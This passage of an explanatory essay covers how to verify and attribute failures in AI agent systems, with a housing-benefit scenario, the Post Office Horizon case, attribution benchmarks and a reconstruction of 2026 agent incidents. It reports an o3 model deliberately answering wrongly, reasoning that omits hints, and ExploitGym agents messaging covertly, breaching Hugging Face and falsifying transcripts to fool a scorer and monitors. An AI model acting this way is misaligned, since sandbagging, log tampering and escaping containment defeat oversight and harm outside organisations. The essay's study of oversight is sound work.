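The third test is closest to an auditor's position in one respect, since the program had no original to compare with and the records came in five formats. However, its false-alarm rate depends on which exemptions are applied. With only the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, the program flagged 37 sound records, or nearly a third. Most of these false alarms had the same harmless cause, which the researchers had already exempted in one format. They extended this exemption to two more formats after reading the records, so the rate calculated afterwards is bound to look better.

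The GPT-5.5 test deals with this problem, because the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before the first run. The paper gives the same date for a late rule change and for the runs, so confirming which came first requires the released files. The program raised no false alarms in 84 records, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.5 per cent, and the test covered only three harnesses. In a later test with the other two harnesses, the program reported 52 of 56 alterations and again raised no false alarms. The 15 SWE-agent records with missing calls don't count as false alarms, because the calls really were missing.

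The second writer needs both the copied model traffic and the log of programs. In another experiment, the researchers changed a failing test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the record. The copied traffic then contained the false result too, but the log of programs still showed the failure. The log exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change.

### What the second writer can't establish

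All this evidence comes from one research team, which ran programming tasks of seven minutes or less on its own computers. A housing claim that waits two days for a clerk or passes through three organisations would be a much harder test.

The method also assumes that the operator, who runs the second writer, is honest. If the contractor controlled both accounts, it could change both. Dai and colleagues reduced this risk by having a public service timestamp the ledger and by asking the model provider for its own copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs. Every copy matched the ledger exactly. The ombudsman may have no such copies, since the contractor could have arranged for the provider not to keep logs.

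When a tool produces the last output of a run, the harness doesn't need to send it back to the model, so the output never passes through the relay. The ledger then shows only whether the program reported success or failure. If the last step of a housing run printed the amount of rent support, the second writer could confirm that the program finished but not the amount. The program that compares the accounts also doesn't check the instructions that the harness writes into the record.

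Even a perfect match between the two accounts shows only that the harness accurately recorded what passed through it. If the fallback model falsely wrote that the landlord had never corrected the rent, both accounts would contain that sentence. The harness can also accurately record a model's written reasoning, but that reasoning is at best weak evidence of why the model acted.

The overhead seems manageable. The software is about 230 lines long, not counting the rules for each format, and the researchers' ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked. The ledger would also contain another copy of the applicant's payslips, which someone would have to protect.

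Some steps in the housing claim already have a second writer. The tax office logged the income query, and the agency's case system logged the clerk's approval, so the ombudsman can compare both with the contractor's record. Nobody outside the contractor has an account of what the retrieval layer returned, so a second writer would be most useful there. Nian and colleagues ask for protection against undetected changes, but that can't replace a separate account of this step.

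### What Horizon's figures were taken to prove

Dai and colleagues describe a record backed only by its own writer as hearsay, and named their study after the courtroom rule against it. Courts are often more trusting than the comparison suggests. In England and Wales, hundreds of people who ran local post offices were convicted, largely on data from one accounting system.

In 1999, the state-owned Post Office began introducing Horizon, a system supplied and maintained by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches. If Horizon showed that a branch should have had £20,000 more than it did, the Post Office treated the difference as a real loss and demanded that the subpostmaster repay it. It could also prosecute subpostmasters itself, without the police or the public prosecutor. In court, the Post Office used the same figures to prove that the money was missing and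 to support the claim that the subpostmaster had stolen it or covered up the loss.

Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage* reports that an average of six subpostmasters or staff were convicted each year in the seven years before Horizon, and that the figure later rose by 766 per cent, which would be about 52 a year. A group of subpostmasters sued, and in December 2019 the High Court found that errors in Horizon could cause shortfalls like the ones they had been blamed for. The Post Office had spent more than £100 million fighting the subpostmasters' claims, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in 2024.

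Subpostmasters also didn't know who else could change their accounts. For years the Post Office denied that anyone could alter a branch's figures remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The 2019 judgment found that Fujitsu staff could. In the older version of Horizon, they could insert a transaction that appeared to come from the subpostmaster. An entry under a subpostmaster's name was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, much like the housing clerk's approval.

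A hash chain might have exposed some later changes to the accounts, but not a balance that was false from the start. A separate copy of each transaction, which neither Fujitsu nor the Post Office could edit, might have helped a subpostmaster find where the two accounts diverged.

### The presumption that computers work

Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, English prosecutors had to show that a computer was operating properly before they could rely on its output. When the Law Commission, which reviews the law, consulted in 1995 on changing this rule, the Post Office supported the change and called the rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". Parliament voted to repeal section 69 in 1999, and the repeal took effect in 2000. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

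A defendant can rebut the presumption, but the evidence needed is usually inside a system that the other side controls. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that this made rebuttal unreasonably difficult for subpostmasters, who were not IT experts and lacked the accounting skills to trace the faults. The Post Office didn't have to show that Horizon was working when a shortfall appeared.

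The presumption has a practical purpose. Text messages, bank statements and phone records all come from computers, and few trials could finish if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* makes this point, and suggests that the law might treat ordinary messages differently from software-generated evidence. It also attributes the Horizon convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and notes that changing the presumption wouldn't stop a party from misleading a court. That is true, but a prosecutor who must show that a system is reliable has a stronger reason to look for its faults.

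From January to April 2025, the ministry asked for evidence on reform. Members of the House of Lords then tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. Their February 2026 proposal would have made prosecutors show that the relevant hardware and software were reliable. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) sets out a softer version from March, which would have abolished the presumption but still let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

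Baroness Chakrabarti, who proposed the amendment, withdrew it on 10 March. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing supporter of the subpostmasters, told the House that after meeting the minister he expected her to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. He added that this would leave the presumption in place. He also cited a letter from the minister describing stricter requirements in France, Germany and India, and pointed out that criminal justice still functioned there.

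The bill has since become the Victims and Courts Act 2026. In September 2026, the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) was still headed "Closed call for evidence", which suggests that the ministry hadn't published its response there. It is unclear whether changes to the Criminal Procedure Rules have followed.

Capture, accounting software that some Post Office branches used before Horizon, has also reached the courts. Lord Beamish told the Lords in March that the Post Office had at first claimed to have no information about it, according to Parallel Parliament. Campaigners worked out how the software worked with help from people who came forward. By March, the first Capture case was going to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing it. The person convicted had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

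In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a computer error could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. The housing applicant would have the same difficulty. An ombudsman's investigation isn't a criminal trial, so the presumption doesn't apply, but an investigator could easily start from the same assumption about the contractor's log. A second record, kept by someone else, would give the applicant something specific to dispute. If the tax office's log showed two queries about her that afternoon and the contractor's showed one, she could ask about the missing query without understanding the rest of the system.

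## Which part caused the outcome

Suppose the tax office's log and the contractor's record agree on every entry, and the ombudsman accepts both as true. The applicant still wants to know why the agency refused her claim. She could be asking which step went wrong, which step changed the outcome, or who is responsible, and the answers may differ.

Suppose the landlord's letter lowers the rent by £20 a month, leaving it just above the limit for support. In such cases the agency's rules allow either a refusal or a partial payment. Given the same five documents, the main model nearly always proposes a partial payment and the fallback model nearly always refuses.

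The search missed a letter it should have found, but this didn't affect the result. The switch to the fallback model did, although the harness followed its instructions and neither model broke a rule. The agency is responsible for the refusal, and the official who let the fallback model write refusals without comparing it with the main one may be too. Repairing the search would fix a real fault, but the next applicant in the same position would still be refused. If the corrected rent were below the limit, however, the search could be both the faulty step and the one that changed the result.

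### Finding the faulty step in a log

Failure attribution is the search for the faulty step in a failed run. Researchers usually test it by giving a language model the run's log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early test, Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents worked together on practical questions, often by searching the web.

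Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the "decisive error" in each log, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The experts were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their answers before discussing them.

Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the same errors. When it read the whole log, it named the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time on average. When it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found, it named the right step 14.2 per cent of the time. No method achieved both figures. Reading the whole log identified the right step only about 9 per cent of the time, less than the 12 per cent expected from guessing. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, every method scored close to zero.

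The methods did better across many cases. In the one hand-designed system, all three correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors. A tool that is nearly useless for explaining why one applicant was refused could therefore help a regulator find out which part of a system fails most often.

*TRAIL*, a paper from the company Patronus AI (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), looked only for faults, whether or not they affected the result. Its annotators found 841 errors in 148 logs. About 42 per cent were formatting errors or failures to follow instructions, and many of these had little impact. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 54.6 per cent for locating errors in logs of research questions and 23.8 per cent in logs of programming tasks. It got both the location and the type of error right only 18.3 and 5.0 per cent of the time. The programming logs averaged more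 than 600,000 tokens, and three of the eight models couldn't process them.

Better logs make it easier to find the step that caused a failure. Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded both for 220 failures in three systems. A model that could search the full log identified the right step 30 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent when the agents' inputs were left out. A contractor who kept OpenTelemetry's default settings would have no record of these inputs.

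The table compares these results with those of *FALAT (2026)*, a method that searches along the dependencies between steps. Its developers tested it on both halves of Who&When.

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best average for each column | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| *FALAT*, automatically generated systems | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| *FALAT*, hand-built system | 73.0% | 29.1% |
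| Chen and colleagues, full logs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full logs and replay of suspect steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The last two rows are from tests in which the model also had the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, the step scores fell to 26.1 and 27.6 per cent. The ombudsman would also have to work without it, because the two sides disagree about the correct answer to the housing claim.

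*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure for a small program trained on failures in which someone had already marked the faulty step. The program compares the wording of log entries and picks the step most likely to be at fault. It found the exact step in 90.86 per cent of 6,257 failures that researchers had caused by planting an error, but in 27.06 per cent of 218 natural failures from Chen and colleagues' collection.

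Planted errors may be easier to spot, but they are also much easier to guess, because the logs containing them have about six candidate steps each, compared with about 27 in the logs with natural errors. The program also had far fewer natural failures to learn from. Whatever the explanation, the 90 per cent figure is weak evidence of how well the program would do on a real housing claim.

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best step scores among the methods compared on four benchmarks. On the two halves of Who&When, its method scored 5.65 and 9.19 percentage points higher than the strongest competing method. The method passes the log through a separate language model and looks for patterns in that model's internal activity, so it reveals nothing about the internal state of the system that failed.

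Using a bigger model may not help much. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems (2026)* found that larger models were not consistently better when researchers only asked them for the faulty step. On the hand-built system's logs, commercial models did only modestly better than much smaller open ones. The examiners in Dai and colleagues' study named the fault in up to 91 per cent of runs, but that fault was a bug in a piece of code, which is probably easier to find than the step at which an agent went wrong.

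The ombudsman could reasonably use such a tool to decide where to look first, but it is not a sound basis for a finding because it picks the wrong step in most natural failures.

### Blaming the step that should have caught the mistake

Finding the step that caused a failure is difficult partly because researchers disagree about which step to blame. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest decisive mistake, while Chen and colleagues choose the point at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a later fact-checking agent misses it, Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the run could still have recovered until then.

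If the landlord's letter would have changed the result, Zhang and colleagues' rule would identify the search as the cause. Chen and colleagues' rule could identify the clerk, whose job was to review refusals, even though his screen may not have shown that the letter existed. If used carelessly, a rule meant to help engineers repair a system would produce the kind of blame that Elish warned about.

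The formal version of this rule also treats failure as inevitable only when every possible continuation fails. A system that makes random choices could nearly always recover by luck, so a literal reading would put most failures at or near the last step. The annotators therefore had to use judgement. Their first-round agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

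*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong? (2026)* also describes such labels as costly and often ambiguous, so another expert might have accepted some of the tools' apparent mistakes.

### A chain with a known cause

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, tests ways of measuring a step's effect on a small invented system, where the causes are part of the design and nobody has to judge them. The system has four steps:

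1. An idle step picks 0 or 1 at random and has no influence on the outcome.
2. A retrieval picks 0 or 1 at random.
3. A second idle step does the same, again with no influence.
4. A tool call copies the retrieval's number 90 per cent of the time and reverses it otherwise.

The outcome is the average of the numbers from the retrieval and the tool call. In the run under review, the steps produced 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the outcome was 1.

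To measure a step's effect, Mahale reruns the step many times and subtracts the original outcome from the average new outcome. The result depends on what happens to the steps that follow.

Suppose all the later steps also choose again, with fresh randomness. After a change to the first idle step, the retrieval is equally likely to produce 0 or 1, so the average outcome is 0.5 and the effect is 0.5 − 1 = −0.50. Letting the retrieval choose again gives the same −0.50. An idle step therefore gets the same score as the retrieval that decided the outcome. Mahale proves that this happens on every run of this chain, so repeating the measurement wouldn't help.

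Suppose the later steps keep the random draws they had in the original run. A change to the first idle step leaves the retrieval at 1 and the outcome at 1, so its effect is 0. If the retrieval changes to 0, the tool call copies it and the outcome falls to 0. The retrieval's new choice is 0 half the time, so the average outcome is 0.5 and the effect is −0.50, which distinguishes the retrieval from the idle step.

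A third calculation forces the later steps to do exactly what they did before, which isolates a step's direct effect.

| Step | Fresh randomness afterwards | Original randomness afterwards | Direct effect only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First idle step | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Second idle step | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Half of the retrieval's effect was direct, and the other half came through the tool call.

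Keeping the original randomness can still mislead. On about one run in ten, the tool call produces 0 if the retrieval produces 1, and 1 if the retrieval produces 0. The outcome is 0.5 either way. The retrieval therefore scores exactly 0, like an idle step, because its direct effect and its effect through the tool call cancel out.

The cancellation is exact only because both numbers count equally towards the outcome. Mahale chose this case as the hardest for the method. Partial cancellation could be more common. Mahale gives the example of a retrieved document that supports approving an application but also causes a later check to raise a warning.

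A step that always does the same thing also scores 0, since rerunning it changes nothing. The housing system's rule that every refusal goes to a clerk would score 0 however much it affected the outcome. A reviewer would have to change the rule to measure its effect.

Even with correct calculations, reviewers can disagree about which step caused the outcome. Jaineet Shah's earlier work, which Mahale builds on, picks the latest step whose effect is still clearly different from zero. In 60 runs of the chain, this rule identified the tool call every time. Picking the step with the largest effect under the original randomness identified the retrieval in 52 of the 60. Shah's rule finds the step where the outcome became settled, while the other finds the step whose choice made the difference. Both are defensible, so anyone who reports a cause has to state which rule they used.

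Mahale didn't test any of this on a live system because no suitable one was available, but the paper includes a detailed plan for comparing ordinary logs with measured causes. The results show that these errors are possible, but not how often they would occur in a benefits agency.

### What a causal analysis needs from the record

Most logs can at best show the order of events. To rerun one step and hold the rest constant, a reviewer needs much more. Mahale sets out twelve requirements, which include:

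- the order of the steps, and which earlier output each one used;
- the inputs and outputs of every step;
- the key that generated each random choice, which must not depend on the text the model was reading;
- the probabilities from which the model picked its words;
- the software and chips that ran the model;
- what each tool returned, when it did so, and whether anyone can safely run it again;
- a fixed rule, with no language model in it, that determines what counts as the outcome.

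The random keys require almost no resources if engineers include them in the design, but nobody can add them afterwards. The word probabilities require the most resources of any item. An analysis is still possible without them, but its estimates are less precise.

The contractor could meet several of these requirements fairly easily. Even the last is manageable if the system records "refuse" or "award" in a separate field, so nobody has to interpret the letter. The clerk is a bigger problem. Mahale's types of step cover models, tools, retrieval, memory and branches, but not people. Nobody can rerun the clerk with the same randomness, and after fourteen months he can't approve the draft again as if he had never seen it. Testing other clerks with flawed drafts would measure the review process, but not his decision that afternoon.

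### What a model's written reasoning proves

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it looks like a quicker way to find out why a model acted. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, consider this text especially important because intentions often appear there before the model acts on them. In one case they cite, OpenAI's o3 wrote that it should deliberately get physics questions wrong, because it expected a penalty for doing too well. Someone who saw only the wrong answers might have concluded that it didn't know the physics.

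A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. In the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. In the rest, the reasoning gave other grounds for the answer.

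The experiment could show this because the researchers controlled the hint, but the ombudsman has only one run. Suppose the fallback model wrote, "The rent is over the limit, so I will refuse." This proves that the model produced the sentence, and it makes the rent a likely reason. It doesn't rule out the influence of something the model never mentioned, such as the note from the applicant's phone enquiry. A statement such as "I will ignore the second letter" would be more informative, especially if the model then ignored it, because it would show that the model had the letter. If the model didn't mention the letter, that would prove very little.

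How much the text reveals also depends on the task. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that a model has more difficulty disguising its reasoning when it can't complete the task without writing that reasoning out. A model can probably compare a rent with a limit without writing out any reasoning.

The 2025 percentages describe models that newer ones have replaced, but newer models don't necessarily leave better evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable, meaning that it's harder to tell from the reasoning what the model is doing. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a method of reading one model's reasoning will work on its successor.

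Customers may not get the original reasoning. OpenAI has withheld it since releasing its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and has offered summaries instead. When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models in 2025, it also began to return summaries of longer reasoning, using a different model to write them. One reason companies do this is to make it harder for competitors to train on the text.

If the ombudsman reads a summary that omits the landlord's letter, either the fallback model's reasoning didn't include the letter or the summarising model left it out. The contractor's record should therefore label the text as original reasoning or a summary, and name the model that wrote it. If the model company keeps the original, the agency should ask for it before the company deletes it on its normal schedule.

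### When a breach is enough

An official might reply that most of this is unnecessary, because institutions often need to know only whether someone broke a rule. If the agency must consider every document an applicant submits, it broke that rule when nobody considered the landlord's letter. The ombudsman can show this from the list of documents the system used and evidence of what the clerk read, and can recommend a new decision without knowing why the search failed or what the model would have done.

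This reply works well in many cases. Parts of the EU AI Act also require only limited detail about causes. As Mahale points out, the Act's right to an explanation covers the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision. It doesn't cover which component produced the output. If only the breach has to be identified, the agency also doesn't need to keep random keys and word probabilities for every claim.

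But a breach isn't always enough to get a remedy. In England and Wales, a court reviewing a public body's decision must normally refuse one if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the error. Compensation usually depends on whether the error caused the loss, and the agency's attempt to recover its costs from the contractor would too. The AI Act also requires providers to investigate serious incidents. Before informing the authorities, they may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

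In such cases, a simple comparison may be enough. Suppose the model company agrees to run the retired fallback model 100 times without the landlord's letter and 100 times with it, and the model refuses 90 times without the letter and 20 times with it. If adding the letter never turns an approval into a refusal, the missing letter made the difference in about 78 per cent of the 90 refusals, since (90 − 20) ÷ 90 ≈ 0.78. A court could conclude from this that the missing letter probably caused this refusal, though the comparison wouldn't prove it. The comparison also leaves out the clerk, who might have rejected the draft.

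The 78 per cent figure also would not show who is responsible. The contractor may have chosen a poor search setting, or the agency may have refused to pay for a better one after the contractor warned it. Either case could produce the same log and test results. To tell them apart, the ombudsman would need to read the contract and emails and question the people who made the choice.

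## How the agent incidents of 2026 were reconstructed

In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of several outside organisations, and investigators had to ask the ombudsman's questions on a much larger scale. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) had already proposed what such investigators need, and we can use its proposals to judge how well the reconstructions went.

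They sort the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors stay the same from one use to the next, such as the model's training or a fault in the harness. Contextual factors belong to the particular task, such as an unclear instruction or a tool that doesn't work. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act, and the term doesn't imply that an agent has a human-like mind. To find out which of these played a part, an investigator needs:

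- activity logs, meaning everything that went into and came out of each component, including the model's written reasoning, with times and identifiers;
- system documentation and access, meaning exact versions, settings and a history of changes, and in serious cases the chance to run the same model again;
- information about the tools, such as what they allowed the agent to do, how it got access, and what state they were in before and afterwards.

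Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports include a redacted version of the logs and that companies keep the full version for investigators. Public databases of AI incidents contain neither version, because they rely on news articles and voluntary reports.

### Two companies with half the evidence each

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to obtain a secret code. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave each other messages on an internal server for software packages, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI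 models and datasets. The agents got in by combining login details that people had left exposed online with previously unknown software flaws.

Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it also told law enforcement. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) says that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model powered it. The tax office in the housing case is in a similar position.

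OpenAI had the other half of the evidence but didn't realise it. According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to agents that had broken into its own cloud systems, but nothing yet suggested a link with Hugging Face.

The link emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those logins after the attack. Its own investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. These matches connected the two companies' findings, as a shared code would connect the records of the housing agency and the tax office, but nobody had planned them. If the agents hadn't set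 off an unrelated alert, OpenAI might have taken much longer to look.

OpenAI also had earlier chances to investigate. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, responders to another alert worked out that agents in an ExploitGym test were leaving messages on the package server, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After the server failed on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't grasped the significance of the messages. So at least some employees had interpreted the evidence correctly in June, but their understanding didn't reach the people who could have acted on it.

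| Event | Discovery | Attribution | Disclosure | Holder of the decisive record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents leave each other messages during training, from 12 May | An OpenAI team, around 26 May | OpenAI, from its own runs | OpenAI's conference talk on 5 August | OpenAI |
| Agents take control of the package server, 26 June to 4 July | OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 5 July | OpenAI, which traced the activity to ExploitGym | To the server software's maker on 6 July; in OpenAI's public report on 26 August | OpenAI |
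| Agents break into Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face | Both companies, by matching their records on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | Both for the link, OpenAI for the agents' reasons |
| Agents break into OpenAI's cloud systems, 19 July | OpenAI's alert the same day | OpenAI, which traced the activity to ExploitGym | OpenAI's conference talk on 5 August | OpenAI |

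### What outsiders could see

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings. It also invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI set the dates the researchers could examine, and the two agreed on seven questions. These didn't include how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. The researchers were allowed to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important without a note in the text, and they say it hadn't. They also acknowledge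 that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that fear of discouraging future invitations affected some drafting decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but the report is probably best read as a cooperative review rather than an inspection.

The researchers began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These later turned out to cover only about 30 per cent of the agents' relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. Until then, the researchers had not known that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, and they had been unable to follow the larger projects from which the attack grew.

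They also checked whether the larger set was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more. With one miss in 100, the true share of traceable messages could still be as low as about 95 per cent, but this check is much better than relying on a company's assurance. The housing ombudsman could do the same by picking refusals at random from the post room's records and asking the contractor to find the run that produced each one.

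| What an investigator needs | What Wijk and colleagues had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | About 1,300 transcripts with the original reasoning, and the contents of the message board | The times of individual actions, and short stretches of many transcripts |
| System documentation and access | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers, and use of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved | Any use of the other model, and some details of its training |
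| Information about tools | The agents' tool calls, and further data on request | Direct access to OpenAI's systems |

About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI model. OpenAI blocked access to it after the incident and told the researchers that its own staff couldn't use it either. The researchers therefore couldn't rerun an agent with, for example, a solvable task to see whether it still joined in.

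### Making sense of 1.2 million entries

OpenAI's copy of the part of the server that held the message board contained about 20 million files and directories. About 1.2 million of these had names starting with "zz", the agents' usual sign for a message, but most were fragments of files that agents had split up to fit the server's limits. After joining the fragments, the researchers had about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages, and they estimated that a few thousand more were still unsorted. Together, these make up the widely reported figure of over 70,000 messages and files, which is about one-seventeenth of the number of "zz" entries.

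Many messages were in a dense shorthand, so the researchers traced them to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. They also estimated when events happened, using moments when an agent had seen the time, for example by asking its computer for the date. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 10:20 at step 200, they put step 150 at 10:10. They tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the rest. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. A timestamp on every action, which Ezell and colleagues include in their list, would have made this estimation unnecessary.

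Nobody could read all the transcripts, since many ran to millions of tokens. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol search them for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving people. The figure of 700 attackers comes from one of these searches. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which often reflected the viewpoint of the agent being studied and contained mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time. An early search for deception missed the falsified transcripts.

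The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol as a reader, although it had also run about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation. A model from another company would have been a less awkward choice. The researchers saw no sign of deception but accept that they might have missed it. They think a careful person with enough time would have made fewer errors, although nobody could have done the work by hand in six days.

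### Falsified transcripts

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contain false tool results. Agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, or none. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The researchers found only small, obvious cases, but they can't rule out better-hidden ones.

OpenAI's report seems to disagree, stating that none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both accounts can be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts OpenAI gave the researchers. A second process recording the commands could have shown which ones actually ran, provided the agents couldn't access it too.

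The earlier messages pose a similar puzzle. OpenAI told the researchers that moving to a new server on 6 July had erased the old message board, but wrote in its own report that it had preserved the old server's storage. The board may have disappeared from the working system but survived in the stored copy, in which case a later investigator could still read the messages from May and June.

### What the agents were after

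The initial explanation was that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers. In July, Fortune (2026) described them as looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's August report still describes an attempt to find or steal solutions.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that this was mostly wrong. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they had little need to steal answers. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. They mainly searched Hugging Face for clues about how to fool this scorer. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the flags.

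The researchers had a model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The researchers didn't have time to check the labels closely, and a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it. However, the agents' behaviour supports the labels. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn how the scorer worked, which would make little sense if they only wanted answers.

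Hugging Face's logs could hardly have shown whether an agent downloaded test data to study the scorer or to copy the answers, because the download looks the same in either case. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a later edit to the published account replaced stronger wording about answer keys with a statement about apparent connections.

There is better agreement on why so many agents cheated. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The outside researchers also saw agents turn to cheating after deciding that their tasks were impossible. Task difficulty is a contextual factor in Ezell and colleagues' sense.

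OpenAI also found system factors when it reviewed past training. Cheating had become more common as training went on, and training had sometimes rewarded it. The outside researchers couldn't check this, because their seven questions didn't cover the origins of the behaviour. They also couldn't establish why many agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They suspect that an outside process shut the agents down, so nobody knows how much further the attack would have gone.

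### Incidents that took longer to surface

Other incidents took months to become known. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, in incidents going back to April. The Australian government received a report on 10 September that an AI agent had accessed a Medicare portal on 18 June. A parliamentary inquiry runs until December 2026, so the public account of that case may well change.

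These investigations also vary in scale. A review by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, covered 122 runs, less than a tenth of the number of transcripts in the Hugging Face case. People can read a much larger share of the evidence themselves when there are so few runs.

METR wants companies to log agent incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. The Hugging Face case supports the proposal, since the outside researchers and OpenAI reached different views of the motive. It also suggests that outside researchers need some right to see the records, because OpenAI decided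 what data to share and whether to invite them back.

### Why a housing claim is harder

OpenAI could reconstruct much of what happened because it had built the models, run the test, hosted the server and kept the original reasoning. In the housing case, the equivalent systems and records are spread across four organisations, and the agency can't order the model company to search its files.

Hugging Face was also likely to notice the intrusion, because it had its own logs and security staff and its systems were visibly under attack. By contrast, a wrongly refused applicant gets an ordinary letter and may not suspect for months that the system overlooked her landlord's correction.

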